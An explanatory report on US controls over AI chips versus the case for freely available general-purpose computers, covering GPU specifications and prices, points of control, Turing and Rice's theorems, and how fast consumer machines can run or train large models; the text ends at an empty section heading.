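# Controlling access to AI chips versus keeping general-purpose computers freely available

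## Chips, computers and the points where access can be controlled

Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models use thousands of expensive computer chips at a time. Since 2022 the United States has used export law to keep the best of these chips out of China. Researchers and officials have proposed going further by registering who owns chips, checking who rents them and building locks into the hardware. Opponents reply that an AI chip is a general-purpose computer, a machine people can program to carry out any computation its memory and speed allow. They argue that anyone should be able to buy one without permission.

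Graphics cards bring the two sides into direct conflict. The American company Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card or GPU (graphics processing unit), in 2025 for demanding video games. It also runs AI models well, and US rules restrict its export to mainland China. By early October 2026, the American computer store chain Micro Center had begun asking buyers of the card for photo identification and a signed promise that it would never leave the country. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* cites a customer who described the process on Reddit after buying a desktop PC with the card inside. Morales (2026), in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, reported that the form also asks where the buyer will install the card. Federal law does not appear to require any of this. The shop's paperwork follows government guidance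 against diversion, the practice of buying goods legally and then moving them to a forbidden destination, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026).

### Parameters, training and inference

The models behind chatbots are neural networks. Nearly everything specific to such a model lies in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Each layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of parameters, adds up the products and passes the result on. A layer that takes in and puts out 4,096 numbers has nearly 17 million parameters in its grid, and each one requires a multiplication and an addition per pass. This operation is called matrix multiplication, and Nvidia says it accounts for the vast majority of a neural network's computation.

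Inference means running the finished model. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the chip makes one pass through the model's layers for each token. Each pass takes roughly two FLOP per parameter. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions.

Training sets the values of the model's parameters. The developer feeds text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The backward calculation is also matrix multiplication and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, so training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. Because this process is repeated for every token, training on ten trillion tokens takes about thirty trillion times the arithmetic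 of producing a single token.

Games now depend on the same operation. Early graphics chips could perform only a fixed set of drawing steps. According to Nvidia's technical paper on the RTX 5090's design, programmers could write their own code for these chips by the early 2000s, and by 2009 graphics software could use them for general parallel calculation. Current cards add "tensor cores", circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction. Games use them for a feature called DLSS, which draws a low-resolution frame and has a neural network fill in the detail. The latest version is a transformer, the same type of network that chatbots use. Another feature, for indirect lighting, trains tiny neural networks while the game is running. Removing the AI circuits from gaming cards would therefore remove features that games already use.

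### Why speed is not enough

Chip makers advertise speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations per second. Total processing performance (TPP), the main score used in US export controls on chips, also measures arithmetic. But a chip can only multiply numbers that reach it, and in AI work, delivering the numbers is often harder than multiplying them.

The first constraint is memory size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces that to 35 GB, with some loss of quality. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so even the compressed model does not fit on one card, and the rest has to be stored in the computer's slower main memory. Training needs even more memory, because the chip must also store the proposed change and some running averages for every parameter. A common method uses about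 16 bytes per parameter in all. If no memory is set aside for working space, a 32 GB card can hold a 16-bit model with 16 billion parameters for inference, but can fully train one with only about 2 billion.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which numbers travel from memory to the arithmetic circuits. In the simplest model design, the chip must read every parameter once to produce each token. A 15-billion-parameter model fills 30 GB. The RTX 5090 moves 1,792 GB per second, so it can read the model about 60 times a second and produce at most about 60 tokens a second for a single user. Those 60 tokens require 1.8 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of the 209.5 trillion that the card can perform. A company with many customers can use more of that capacity by processing hundreds of requests each time the chip reads the parameters, but a hobbyist with one conversation cannot.

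Links between chips matter when a model is too big for one chip or a developer wants to train faster than one chip allows. The chips then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and during training they also have to synchronise every parameter update. If the links are slow, even fast chips sit idle while they wait for each other's data. Fast links are a large part of what a data-centre GPU offers over a gaming card.

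### Three classes of hardware

Consumer GPUs are graphics cards for games, and the RTX 5090 is the most powerful that Nvidia sells. It launched at $1,999, but by October 2026 it usually cost more than $7,000, TechSpot reported. A worldwide shortage of memory chips explains much of the rise. AI companies also create direct demand for the cards. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) described cards going into servers when the cheapest American listings had just passed $5,000.

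Prosumer hardware covers workstation cards and high-memory desktop computers that individuals and small firms can buy. The price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, reached $16,000 in August 2026, up from $7,600 for pre-orders in early 2025, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*. Buyers who choose it over the RTX 5090 gaming card are mostly paying for more memory. Both cards use the same GB202 chip, with 188 of its 192 processing units switched on in the workstation card and 170 in the RTX 5090, as Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* explained. The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 GB of memory and exactly as many cores as the RTX 5090, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*.

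Owners can adapt gaming cards for AI work by soldering on larger memory chips. Chinese workshops have reportedly been doing this, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study that the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy produced before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Data-centre GPUs go into large server installations. In early 2026 the Trump administration conditionally approved the sale of one of them, Nvidia's H200, to China, as Manufacturing Business Technology reported in *Nvidia Gets Conditional Greenlight to Sell AI Chip to China*. Nvidia has newer data-centre GPUs than the H200, which matches the arithmetic speed of the older H100. Researchers use the H100 as a unit of computing power. One "H100-equivalent" is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and an RTX 5090 runs at about a fifth of that speed.

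Nvidia publishes no list price for the H200. IAPS found that high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre ones, so the RTX 5090's launch price suggests that an H200 costs $20,000 or more. Scarcity can push prices for data-centre hardware much higher. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*, reported a Chinese black-market price of $1.1 million for hardware from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, double the original cost. That price is more plausible for a server with several chips than for a single chip.

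| | RTX 5090 (consumer) | RTX PRO 6000 (prosumer) | H200 (data-centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Usually over $7,000 | $16,000 | Perhaps $20,000 or more |
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| Peak speed, in trillions of operations per second | 209.5 (16-bit); 3,352 (4-bit) | 4,000 (4-bit) | About 990 (16-bit) |
| Fastest link to other chips | About 128 GB/s | About 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

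The 4-bit speeds come from Nvidia's specifications and are on the high side, because they assume the chip can skip zeros. They still allow a fair comparison of the two cards, and the workstation card is only about a fifth faster.

IAPS also calculated that consumer GPUs gave three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar as data-centre GPUs. The RTX 5090's price has since risen about three and a half times. Most of that advantage has probably gone, unless data-centre chip prices have risen at a similar rate.

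### The points of control

A chip passes through many hands between the factory and the finished computation, and a government could put a check at any of these stages:

- Manufacture: chip designers and the factories that work for them would limit what they make and for whom.
- Sale: shops and distributors would check who is buying.
- Export: the seller's government would grant or refuse licences, and its customs officers would enforce them.
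- Ownership: a public registry would record who holds which chips, or cap how many one person may hold.
- Rental: cloud companies, which let customers use distant chips over the internet, would vet those customers.
- Use: chip makers would build in technical locks, or forbid certain uses in their software licences.

Most existing law applies at the point of export, and it can treat neighbouring products differently. The RTX 5080, the next gaming card down from the RTX 5090, is outside the US controls on China, as Asia Times pointed out. Nvidia also designed a card for China alone, the RTX 5090 D v2, and cut its memory from 32 GB to 24 GB to comply with US rules. The importing country can block chips too, as Chinese customs did in May 2026 when they refused to let this card in, according to Peddie in *Second best not good enough says China*.

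Export law now also covers the rental of computing power. On 19 November 2026 the US government published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to any foreign data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers.

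Private companies already impose weaker controls on sale and use. Micro Center's declaration is a check at sale. Two people in the Reddit discussion also claimed that the shop refuses anyone who has previously bought an RTX 5090. If they are right, the retailer has introduced something close to an ownership cap without any law requiring it. IAPS noted that Nvidia's software licence forbids running many of its consumer cards in data centres, though servers full of RTX 5090s suggest that some operators ignore this.

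Researchers have discussed stronger versions since at least February 2024, when a group from OpenAI and several universities published a paper on governing AI through computing power. They argued that hardware is a practical place to regulate because so few companies supply it. Their options included a global registry with an identifier for each chip, and "kill switches" for turning off misused chips remotely, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*. They also warned that a criminal who gained control of a kill switch could disable legitimate users' chips.

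### Two positions

Supporters of gating want the purchase, ownership or use of AI hardware to depend on permission, registration or a technical lock. They argue that dangerous AI capabilities require computing power, which governments can count and withhold, unlike published software. They disagree about which machines to cover, and many would exempt home computers.

Supporters of open availability want anyone to be able to buy, own and program computing devices without permission. They argue that computers are Turing-complete (able, given enough memory and time, to compute anything that any other computer can), so a rule about AI chips is really a rule about computers. They also believe that wide ownership makes a country more secure. A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware article wrote, "Don't let them gimp consumer hardware."

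### Three aims that need different controls

People who favour gating often have different goals in mind, and a control that serves one of them may be useless for another.

The American export rules are meant to deny chips to a rival state. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that foreign access to large amounts of computing power could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Because quantity is what matters, a control that leaves the rival with half the chips it wanted is useful even if smugglers get some through. The November rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. Ordinary American owners matter to this aim only as possible sources of leaks, which is why a PC buyer can be asked to sign a form about exports.

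Preventing misuse by individuals through hardware policy is much harder. Someone could use a model to mount a cyberattack or help make a pathogen, and might need only one machine. Export rules don't stop a person from buying a card in Ohio and keeping it there. The 2024 paper acknowledges that some specialised models with dangerous capabilities, including ones that predict how proteins fold, need so little computing power that limits on chips won't stop a malicious user, and that governments will need other policies for them.

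Limiting the training of more powerful models is a different aim because it would also restrain American and allied companies. IAPS estimated the hardware behind a cutting-edge model at tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs, so a regulator could watch the large clusters in a modest number of very large buildings and ignore nearly every private owner. Gaming cards would matter only if someone could gather enough of them, and connect them well enough, to do a data centre's work.

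## What it means that any computer can run any model

Opponents of controlling access to AI chips base much of their case on mathematician Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine, given the right instructions, can do the work of any other computing machine. The proof is sound and applies to AI models, but it doesn't address how long the work takes, which matters a great deal for hardware policy.

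### The universal machine

Turing imagined a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and follows a fixed table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol on the square, and specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. One table might add numbers and another might sort a list. Turing then wrote a table for a universal machine, which could imitate any of the others. The user writes the other machine's rules on the tape, in what we would now call a program, followed by that machine's input. The universal machine follows those rules step by step and produces the same output as the other machine would.

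The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the broader claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed instructions with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove it, because "following fixed instructions" is not a mathematical term, but the standard attempts to define the idea precisely are all equivalent to Turing's. The argument about AI models barely depends on the thesis, because a chatbot already runs on a digital computer as machine instructions, and Turing's proof applies to those directly.

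A finished model consists of a very long list of parameters and a program for using them. The program can be tiny. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote one that runs GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, in about 3,000 bytes of code, roughly a page of text. Carlini admits in *chat gpt 2 in c* that the replies are "pretty terrible", but this is mostly due to GPT-2 rather than the program. For each token, such a program does a finite amount of arithmetic to score every possible next token, then picks one, usually with the help of a random-number routine. It repeats this until the reply ends.

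A universal machine can carry out all of those steps. A chip with no floating-point circuits can do the same arithmetic with whole-number instructions. If it also rounds the same way and adds in the same order, its answer will match to the last bit. Engineers care about this exactness in practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote special software to make training and inference agree bit for bit, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on two models with published parameters.

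### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, no real computer is Turing-complete, because that would require unlimited memory. A machine with 64 kilobytes (KB) of memory, for example, cannot hold a model of several hundred gigabytes.

A computer with too little memory to hold a model can still run it from external storage. It can load a few rows of a parameter grid, multiply by them, keep the running totals and discard the rows before loading the next ones. The working memory has to hold little more than the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, which is short even in huge models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026). Its list has 7,168 entries, according to Kimi's model card, which comes to about 14 KB at two bytes per entry. The model also needs a record of the conversation so far, which the computer can keep on disk. If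 one disk is too small, the program can ask the computer's owner to insert the next, as many games did in the 1980s.

Any general-purpose computer can run any model if its owner supplies enough storage and waits long enough. For current models, storage is easy to find, since a 1-terabyte drive can hold a very large model in compressed form, but the time required is a bigger obstacle.

### A computer that runs every program except one

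In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference, the science-fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that lawmakers keep asking for a computer that runs every program except the one they dislike, which nobody knows how to build. He compared this to asking for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. Robbers use wheels to escape, but no legislator would demand such a wheel, because nobody knows how to make one. A legislature can, however, ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without the phone is still a car. Doctorow thought lawmakers were making their request because they saw computers as being like cars and programs as being like optional features.

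Doctorow argued that companies instead sell a complete computer with extra software that watches the owner and blocks forbidden programs, or "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". His examples came from the fight over music and game copying. Sony put software on six million audio CDs that was meant to prevent copying and hid itself from the computer's owner. Nintendo's 3DS console checked its own system software and disabled itself if it found signs of tampering. Each measure also needed another to protect it. After locking a file, a company had to hide the key, and then stop anyone who found the key from publishing it. Doctorow expected industries with more serious worries than music copying to demand the same kind of restrictions. He conceded that some future programs would be frightening, but argued that banning them from general-purpose computers would still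 fail.

This argument applies well to AI models. The program that a ban would target is a page of code that multiplies matrices, an operation games already rely on. The parameters are a file, which nobody can recall once a developer has published it. DeepSeek, for example, released the V4 parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change them.

Locks do stop some people, though, a point Doctorow's talk covers only briefly. Most game console owners never run unapproved software. This hardly mattered for music, because one person who broke the lock could supply everyone else. A lock on AI hardware would be similarly weak against misuse by individuals, because one skilled person can be enough to cause harm. But a lock that is tedious to remove might still be worth having against a rival state that wants hundreds of thousands of chips.

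### What Rice's theorem adds

Doctorow claimed that nobody knows how to engineer such a computer. Part of the difficulty is permanent. The American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The proof applies to properties of which outputs a program gives for which inputs, such as whether it answers questions exactly as DeepSeek's model does, but not to properties of the program's text, such as whether it is longer than a page.

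A perfect detector for a banned model cannot exist. If a company had one, it could take any program P and write a new one that runs P, ignores the result, and then answers the user's question with the banned model. The new program would behave exactly like the banned model if P finishes, and would never answer if P runs forever. The detector's output for the new program would therefore show whether P finishes, but Turing proved that no program can determine that for every P.

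Rice's theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but it allows one that catches most copies of a model and sometimes makes mistakes, as antivirus software does. It also allows a lock that accepts only programs on an approved list, because checking a list doesn't require understanding what a program does. Phone and console makers already use locks like this.

A detector can also look for the exact contents of a known file. Many photocopiers block banknotes by looking for a printed pattern of small circles. This works fairly well, because a forger who leaves out the pattern makes a worse forgery. A model's parameters have no such fixed pattern. Their owner can reorder the units inside a layer to get a different file that computes the same thing, or round the numbers slightly to get one that computes nearly the same thing.

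Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a finite machine, an inspector could in principle follow a program until it stopped or began to repeat itself. This is impractical because even a computer with 64 KB of memory has 2^524,288 possible states, a number with nearly 158,000 digits.

The theorem does not apply to limits on speed and memory, because they do not depend on what a program computes. Anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps. A card with 24 GB of memory cannot hold 30 GB of parameters, whatever they are for. Nvidia could cut the memory of its card for China without identifying any forbidden program. An official can likewise read a chip's total processing performance from its specifications.

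### A transformer on a 1982 home computer

In April 2026, adunk (2026) shared a literal demonstration of the universality argument on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The post, *Soul Player C64*, was about a transformer running on a Commodore 64. The *'AI hardware' directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, credits the work to a programmer called gizmo64k. The Commodore 64 came out in 1982 with a 1 MHz processor and 64 KB of memory (*A 256 Byte Autostart Fast Loader for the Commodore 64*).

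The model has two layers and about 25,000 parameters of one byte each. It represents each token as a list of 32 numbers, compared with 7,168 in Kimi K3. It is still a transformer, and it uses the same kinds of operation as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, written by hand in the processor's own instructions. The whole program fits on a floppy disk and runs on an unmodified Commodore 64. In *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, adunk reports that each token takes about 60 seconds to produce.

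The Commodore 64 transformer's output is poor. The project's description warns of broken sentences, and one user who typed that they were drowning got the reply "YOU' HERE!" A commenter on the forum suspected that a simple table of which words tend to follow which would predict text better. The theoretical point still holds, since the Commodore 64 does run a transformer. The replies are weak mainly because the model is so small. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 64 million times as many parameters.

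### One large model on four machines

That larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is a good one for testing the argument with numbers. DeepSeek's own evaluation put it roughly three to six months behind the best closed models of the time on reasoning. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Like most very large models, it is a "mixture of experts", meaning that many of its layers contain many small sub-networks and the model selects only a few of them for each token.

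In a model like this, the rule of two FLOP per parameter applies only to the active parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to its methods. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore needs about 98 billion FLOP per token. The computer must also read the active parameters. DeepSeek stores the experts in 4-bit form, and if every parameter took 4 bits, the whole model would occupy 800 GB and the active part 24.5 GB. The real files are somewhat larger. For one user with a short conversation, the minimum time per token is the larger of two numbers:

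- arithmetic time = 2 × active parameters ÷ operations per second
- reading time = size of the active parameters ÷ bytes read per second

The Commodore 64 demonstration gives a rough speed for the oldest machine. Sixty seconds per token at 1 MHz is 60 million processor cycles, or 2,400 for each of the 25,000 parameters. At that rate, 49 billion parameters take 3.7 years. The floppy drive adds about two years if it delivers 400 bytes a second, a typical speed for the standard drive, because the slow processor cannot do much arithmetic while it waits for data. The total is nearly six years per token. Storing the model would take 4.7 million disk sides at 170 KB each, and about 144,000 of them would have to be loaded for every token.

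Better programming could cut the time to about four months per token. The processor has no multiply instruction, but a careful programmer might get a small multiplication and addition down to about 100 cycles, and faster disk routines could speed up the drive perhaps tenfold. A 500-token answer, a little under 400 words, would still take around 175 years.

A recent laptop can perform at least a trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes a tenth of a second. But the parameters do not fit in its memory, and a good internal drive reads about 5 GB per second, so reading 24.5 GB takes about five seconds.

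An RTX 5090, the most powerful gaming card on sale, does the same arithmetic in half a thousandth of a second. If the whole model fitted in its memory, the card could read the active part in 14 thousandths of a second and produce about 70 tokens a second. But the model is 25 times too big, and the selected experts change from token to token, so the computer has to keep fetching them from its drive. With a drive like the laptop's, that again takes about five seconds per token, so the card is barely faster than the laptop. A desktop with more than 800 GB of main memory would take about 0.4 seconds per token, because the link to the card carries about 64 GB per second in each direction. Both machines could save some time by keeping the layers that every token uses in memory.

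A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of fast memory, enough for the whole model, and can read the active part in 0.6 milliseconds. Real systems are much slower than this minimum time per token because the chips have to exchange results at every layer. Nvidia reports just over 150 tokens per second for each user, or nearly 7 milliseconds per token, on its GB200 NVL72, a much larger system with 72 GPUs.

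| Machine | Arithmetic per token | Reading per token | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 with floppy disks | 3.7 years | 1.9 years | About 2,800 years |
| Laptop with a fast drive | 0.1 seconds | 5 seconds | About 40 minutes |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 and the same drive | 0.0005 seconds | 5 seconds | About 40 minutes |
| Server with eight H200s | 0.00001 seconds | 0.0006 seconds | 0.3 seconds at best; over 3 seconds at Nvidia's measured rate |

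Forty minutes is a long wait for an answer, but not prohibitive. A laptop left running all day would produce about 17,000 tokens, or some 13,000 words. But current models often write a great deal before they answer. DeepSeek's best scores come from a mode in which the model reasons at length, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take the laptop more than a day. An AI agent that used a million tokens to work on a piece of software would need eight weeks.

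These times depend heavily on the choice of model. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would take about twice as long per token, and it would not fit in the eight-GPU server. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, has 13 billion, so the laptop could produce a token in a little over a second. Models small enough to fit in a gaming card's memory run far faster, which is why measurements on consumer machines show much higher speeds than this test.

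### Training on one graphics card

Training multiplies the problem by the number of tokens in the training data. Epoch AI uses the same formula as most researchers:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count again includes only the active parameters. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion FLOP, or 9.7 × 10^24.

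A run of 10^26 FLOP is about ten times larger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and a 2025 California law both used that figure to identify the most powerful models. Epoch AI finds that large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of a chip's peak speed. At 38% of its 16-bit peak, an RTX 5090 delivers 8 × 10^13 useful FLOP per second. At that rate, one card would need 1.25 × 10^12 seconds, or about 40,000 years, to complete the run.

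To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 cards, even if the cards could exchange data instantly. Epoch AI's range for useful speed gives a count between about 110,000 and 184,000. At $7,000 each, 145,000 cards would cost about $1 billion. At their rated 575 watts each, they would draw about 83 megawatts, not counting the computers that house them.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on one RTX 5090 | Cards to finish in 100 days |
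|---|---|---|---|
| The original transformer (2017) | 7 × 10^18 | 1 day | 1 |
| OpenAI's iGPT-L, an image model (2020) | 8.1 × 10^21 | 3 years | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, main run | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3,800 years | 14,000 |
| A 10^26 FLOP run | 10^26 | 40,000 years | 145,000 |

The FLOP figures for the two oldest models are Epoch AI's worked examples. Even when Epoch AI is confident in such an estimate, it allows for an error of a factor of three either way. Training with 8-bit numbers might double the card's speed. If the estimate were three times too high and the card ran twice as fast, a single owner would still wait more than 6,000 years.

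The times also assume that the model fits in the card's memory. At the common rate of 16 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro requires about 26 terabytes, 800 times what the card has. External storage can make up for the missing memory here too. The *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues on training models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. But even if the model fits, training a conventional 100-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would occupy an RTX 5090 for about 475 years. Adjusting an existing model of that size on ten million tokens takes only 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which the same card could do in about a day, so a limit that stops one person from creating a frontier model does little to stop them from modifying one.

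### Rules about programs and rules about quantities

A law requiring manufacturers to sell only computers that cannot run DeepSeek-V4-Pro would outlaw ordinary laptops, because any general-purpose computer can run any model. The laptop is a better example than the Commodore 64 because some people would tolerate waiting five seconds per token. Legislators could still make it a crime to run or share the model, just as they punish people who print counterfeit money on ordinary printers, but they would have to rely on detection and punishment because the computer itself would not prevent the crime.

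A rule about AI chips need not be a rule about all computers if it counts operations per second, gigabytes or the number of chips. A laptop could eventually complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, but it would not finish this century. If a government can keep 145,000 cards, or the equivalent in data-centre chips, from one developer, it can prevent that run without inspecting any code. Developers can hide chips or spread training across many sites, so whether governments can do this is a practical question that Turing's proof cannot settle.

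The better objection to limits on quantity is that they become less effective as methods improve, because the same amount of arithmetic then produces a more capable model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the laptop needs five seconds per token instead of nearly three minutes. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report, claims about two and a half times the scaling efficiency of the company's previous model, K2. A regulator who wanted to keep a particular capability out of private hands would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers. A limit meant to keep a rival state behind remains more effective, because the country with more chips can use the improved methods too.

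## What privately owned machines can run and train today

A gaming card runs a model quickly only when the whole model fits in its memory, so most owners choose models far smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090 could run models as capable as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

### The best model that fits on one card

The group first worked out how large a model the card can hold. Rounded to 4 bits, a parameter takes about 0.54 bytes, so 40 billion parameters fill 21.6 GB. The record of an 8,000-token conversation adds about 7 GB, and supporting software about 2 GB. That uses nearly all of the card's 32 GB, so the group set the limit at 40 billion parameters (28 billion for the RTX 4090, the previous top card). It then drew one trend line through the best scores of open-weight models under the limit and another through the best scores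 of any model, and measured the average time between the two lines.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite that includes the two tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

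LG AI Research released EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters, in July 2025. It scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, one point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. By July 2025 the leading closed model, xAI's Grok 4, had reached 87%.

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result, which depends on people's preferences, shows the longest lag and is consistent with that warning. The 40-billion-parameter limit is also too high for some long tasks, because models that reason at length can average 20,000 tokens of output. A record of that length takes about 16 GB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

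Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, contains no later measurement for gaming cards. *The LLM Time Machine* provides some newer evidence, but only from one laptop, a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best local model of September 2024 had 72 billion parameters, scored 71% on MMLU-Pro and produced 8 tokens a second. The best one of April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, had 27 billion parameters, scored 86% and produced 22 tokens a second. It would fit easily on an RTX 5090. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 86% in March 2025, so the lag on this test was about 13 months. This is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because the leading models' scores were already close together near the top of MMLU-Pro by then.

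In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), the founder of a company that supports local AI, predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, within about 18 months. The prediction relies on the "densing law", a finding from 51 open models that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every three and a half months. Going from 744 billion to 40 billion parameters takes a little over four halvings, or about 15 months. However, the law is based on older tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, and may not hold for long tasks.

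### Open-weight models of any size

An owner with more money or patience can run larger models. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the top open model on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

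The group gave two reasons why four months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, and the index cannot include a model that nobody outside the laboratory has tested.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the first reason. It finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Some of that difference may come from problems with the testing. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores, and OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests.

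Other measurements on public tests also put open models around four to six months behind closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on coding and other agent tasks, and that GLM-5.2 took six months to overtake GPT-5.2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. The latest figures, from 3 December 2026, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

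People who use the models for work tend to see a larger gap. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 in their tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes open models as less useful for theoretical physics and cites a rule of thumb that they trail closed models by six months to a year. That range is probably a better guide to practical ability than the four-month figure.

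### How large models fit into small machines

Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so parameters lose precision. To limit the loss, software divides the parameters into small blocks, often of 32, and stores a scaling factor for each block. If the largest parameter in a block is 0.07, the factor might be 0.01, and the software stores every parameter in the block as a whole number from −7 to 7. A parameter of 0.0234 becomes 2, which the chip converts back to 0.02. With the scaling factors included, a 4-bit parameter takes slightly more than half a byte. The model therefore needs a little over a quarter of the memory it would at 16 bits, and the chip has proportionally less data to read.

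Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces arithmetic and reading from memory, but the whole model must still be stored. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) reports tests of two such models on one high-memory Nvidia machine. A 108 GB model with 10 billion active parameters produced 30 tokens a second. A model more than four times the size, at 480 GB with 32 billion active parameters, still produced 17.

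Because each token uses so few experts, an owner can keep most of them in the computer's main memory, which is slower than a graphics card's memory but cheaper. Axel Labs ran the 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash this way with a single RTX 4090, according to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026). The card has 24 GB of memory, and the model takes up at least 370 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so nearly all of it had to be kept in main memory.

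In distillation, a developer has a stronger model answer many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and trains a smaller model to predict those answers token by token. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series this way. The resulting model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, while Alibaba's own version scored 47%, according to data from Epoch AI. Distillation also works between companies, and Cloutier and colleagues see it as one reason closed laboratories cannot keep their advances to themselves for long.

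The last technique is to use a computer with a different memory design. In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has its own small, fast memory. Apple's Mac Studio and Nvidia's DGX Spark have one large pool that the main processor and the graphics circuits share. This memory is slower than a gaming card's, but a single desktop machine can have 128 or 256 GB of it.

### The memory that a large model needs

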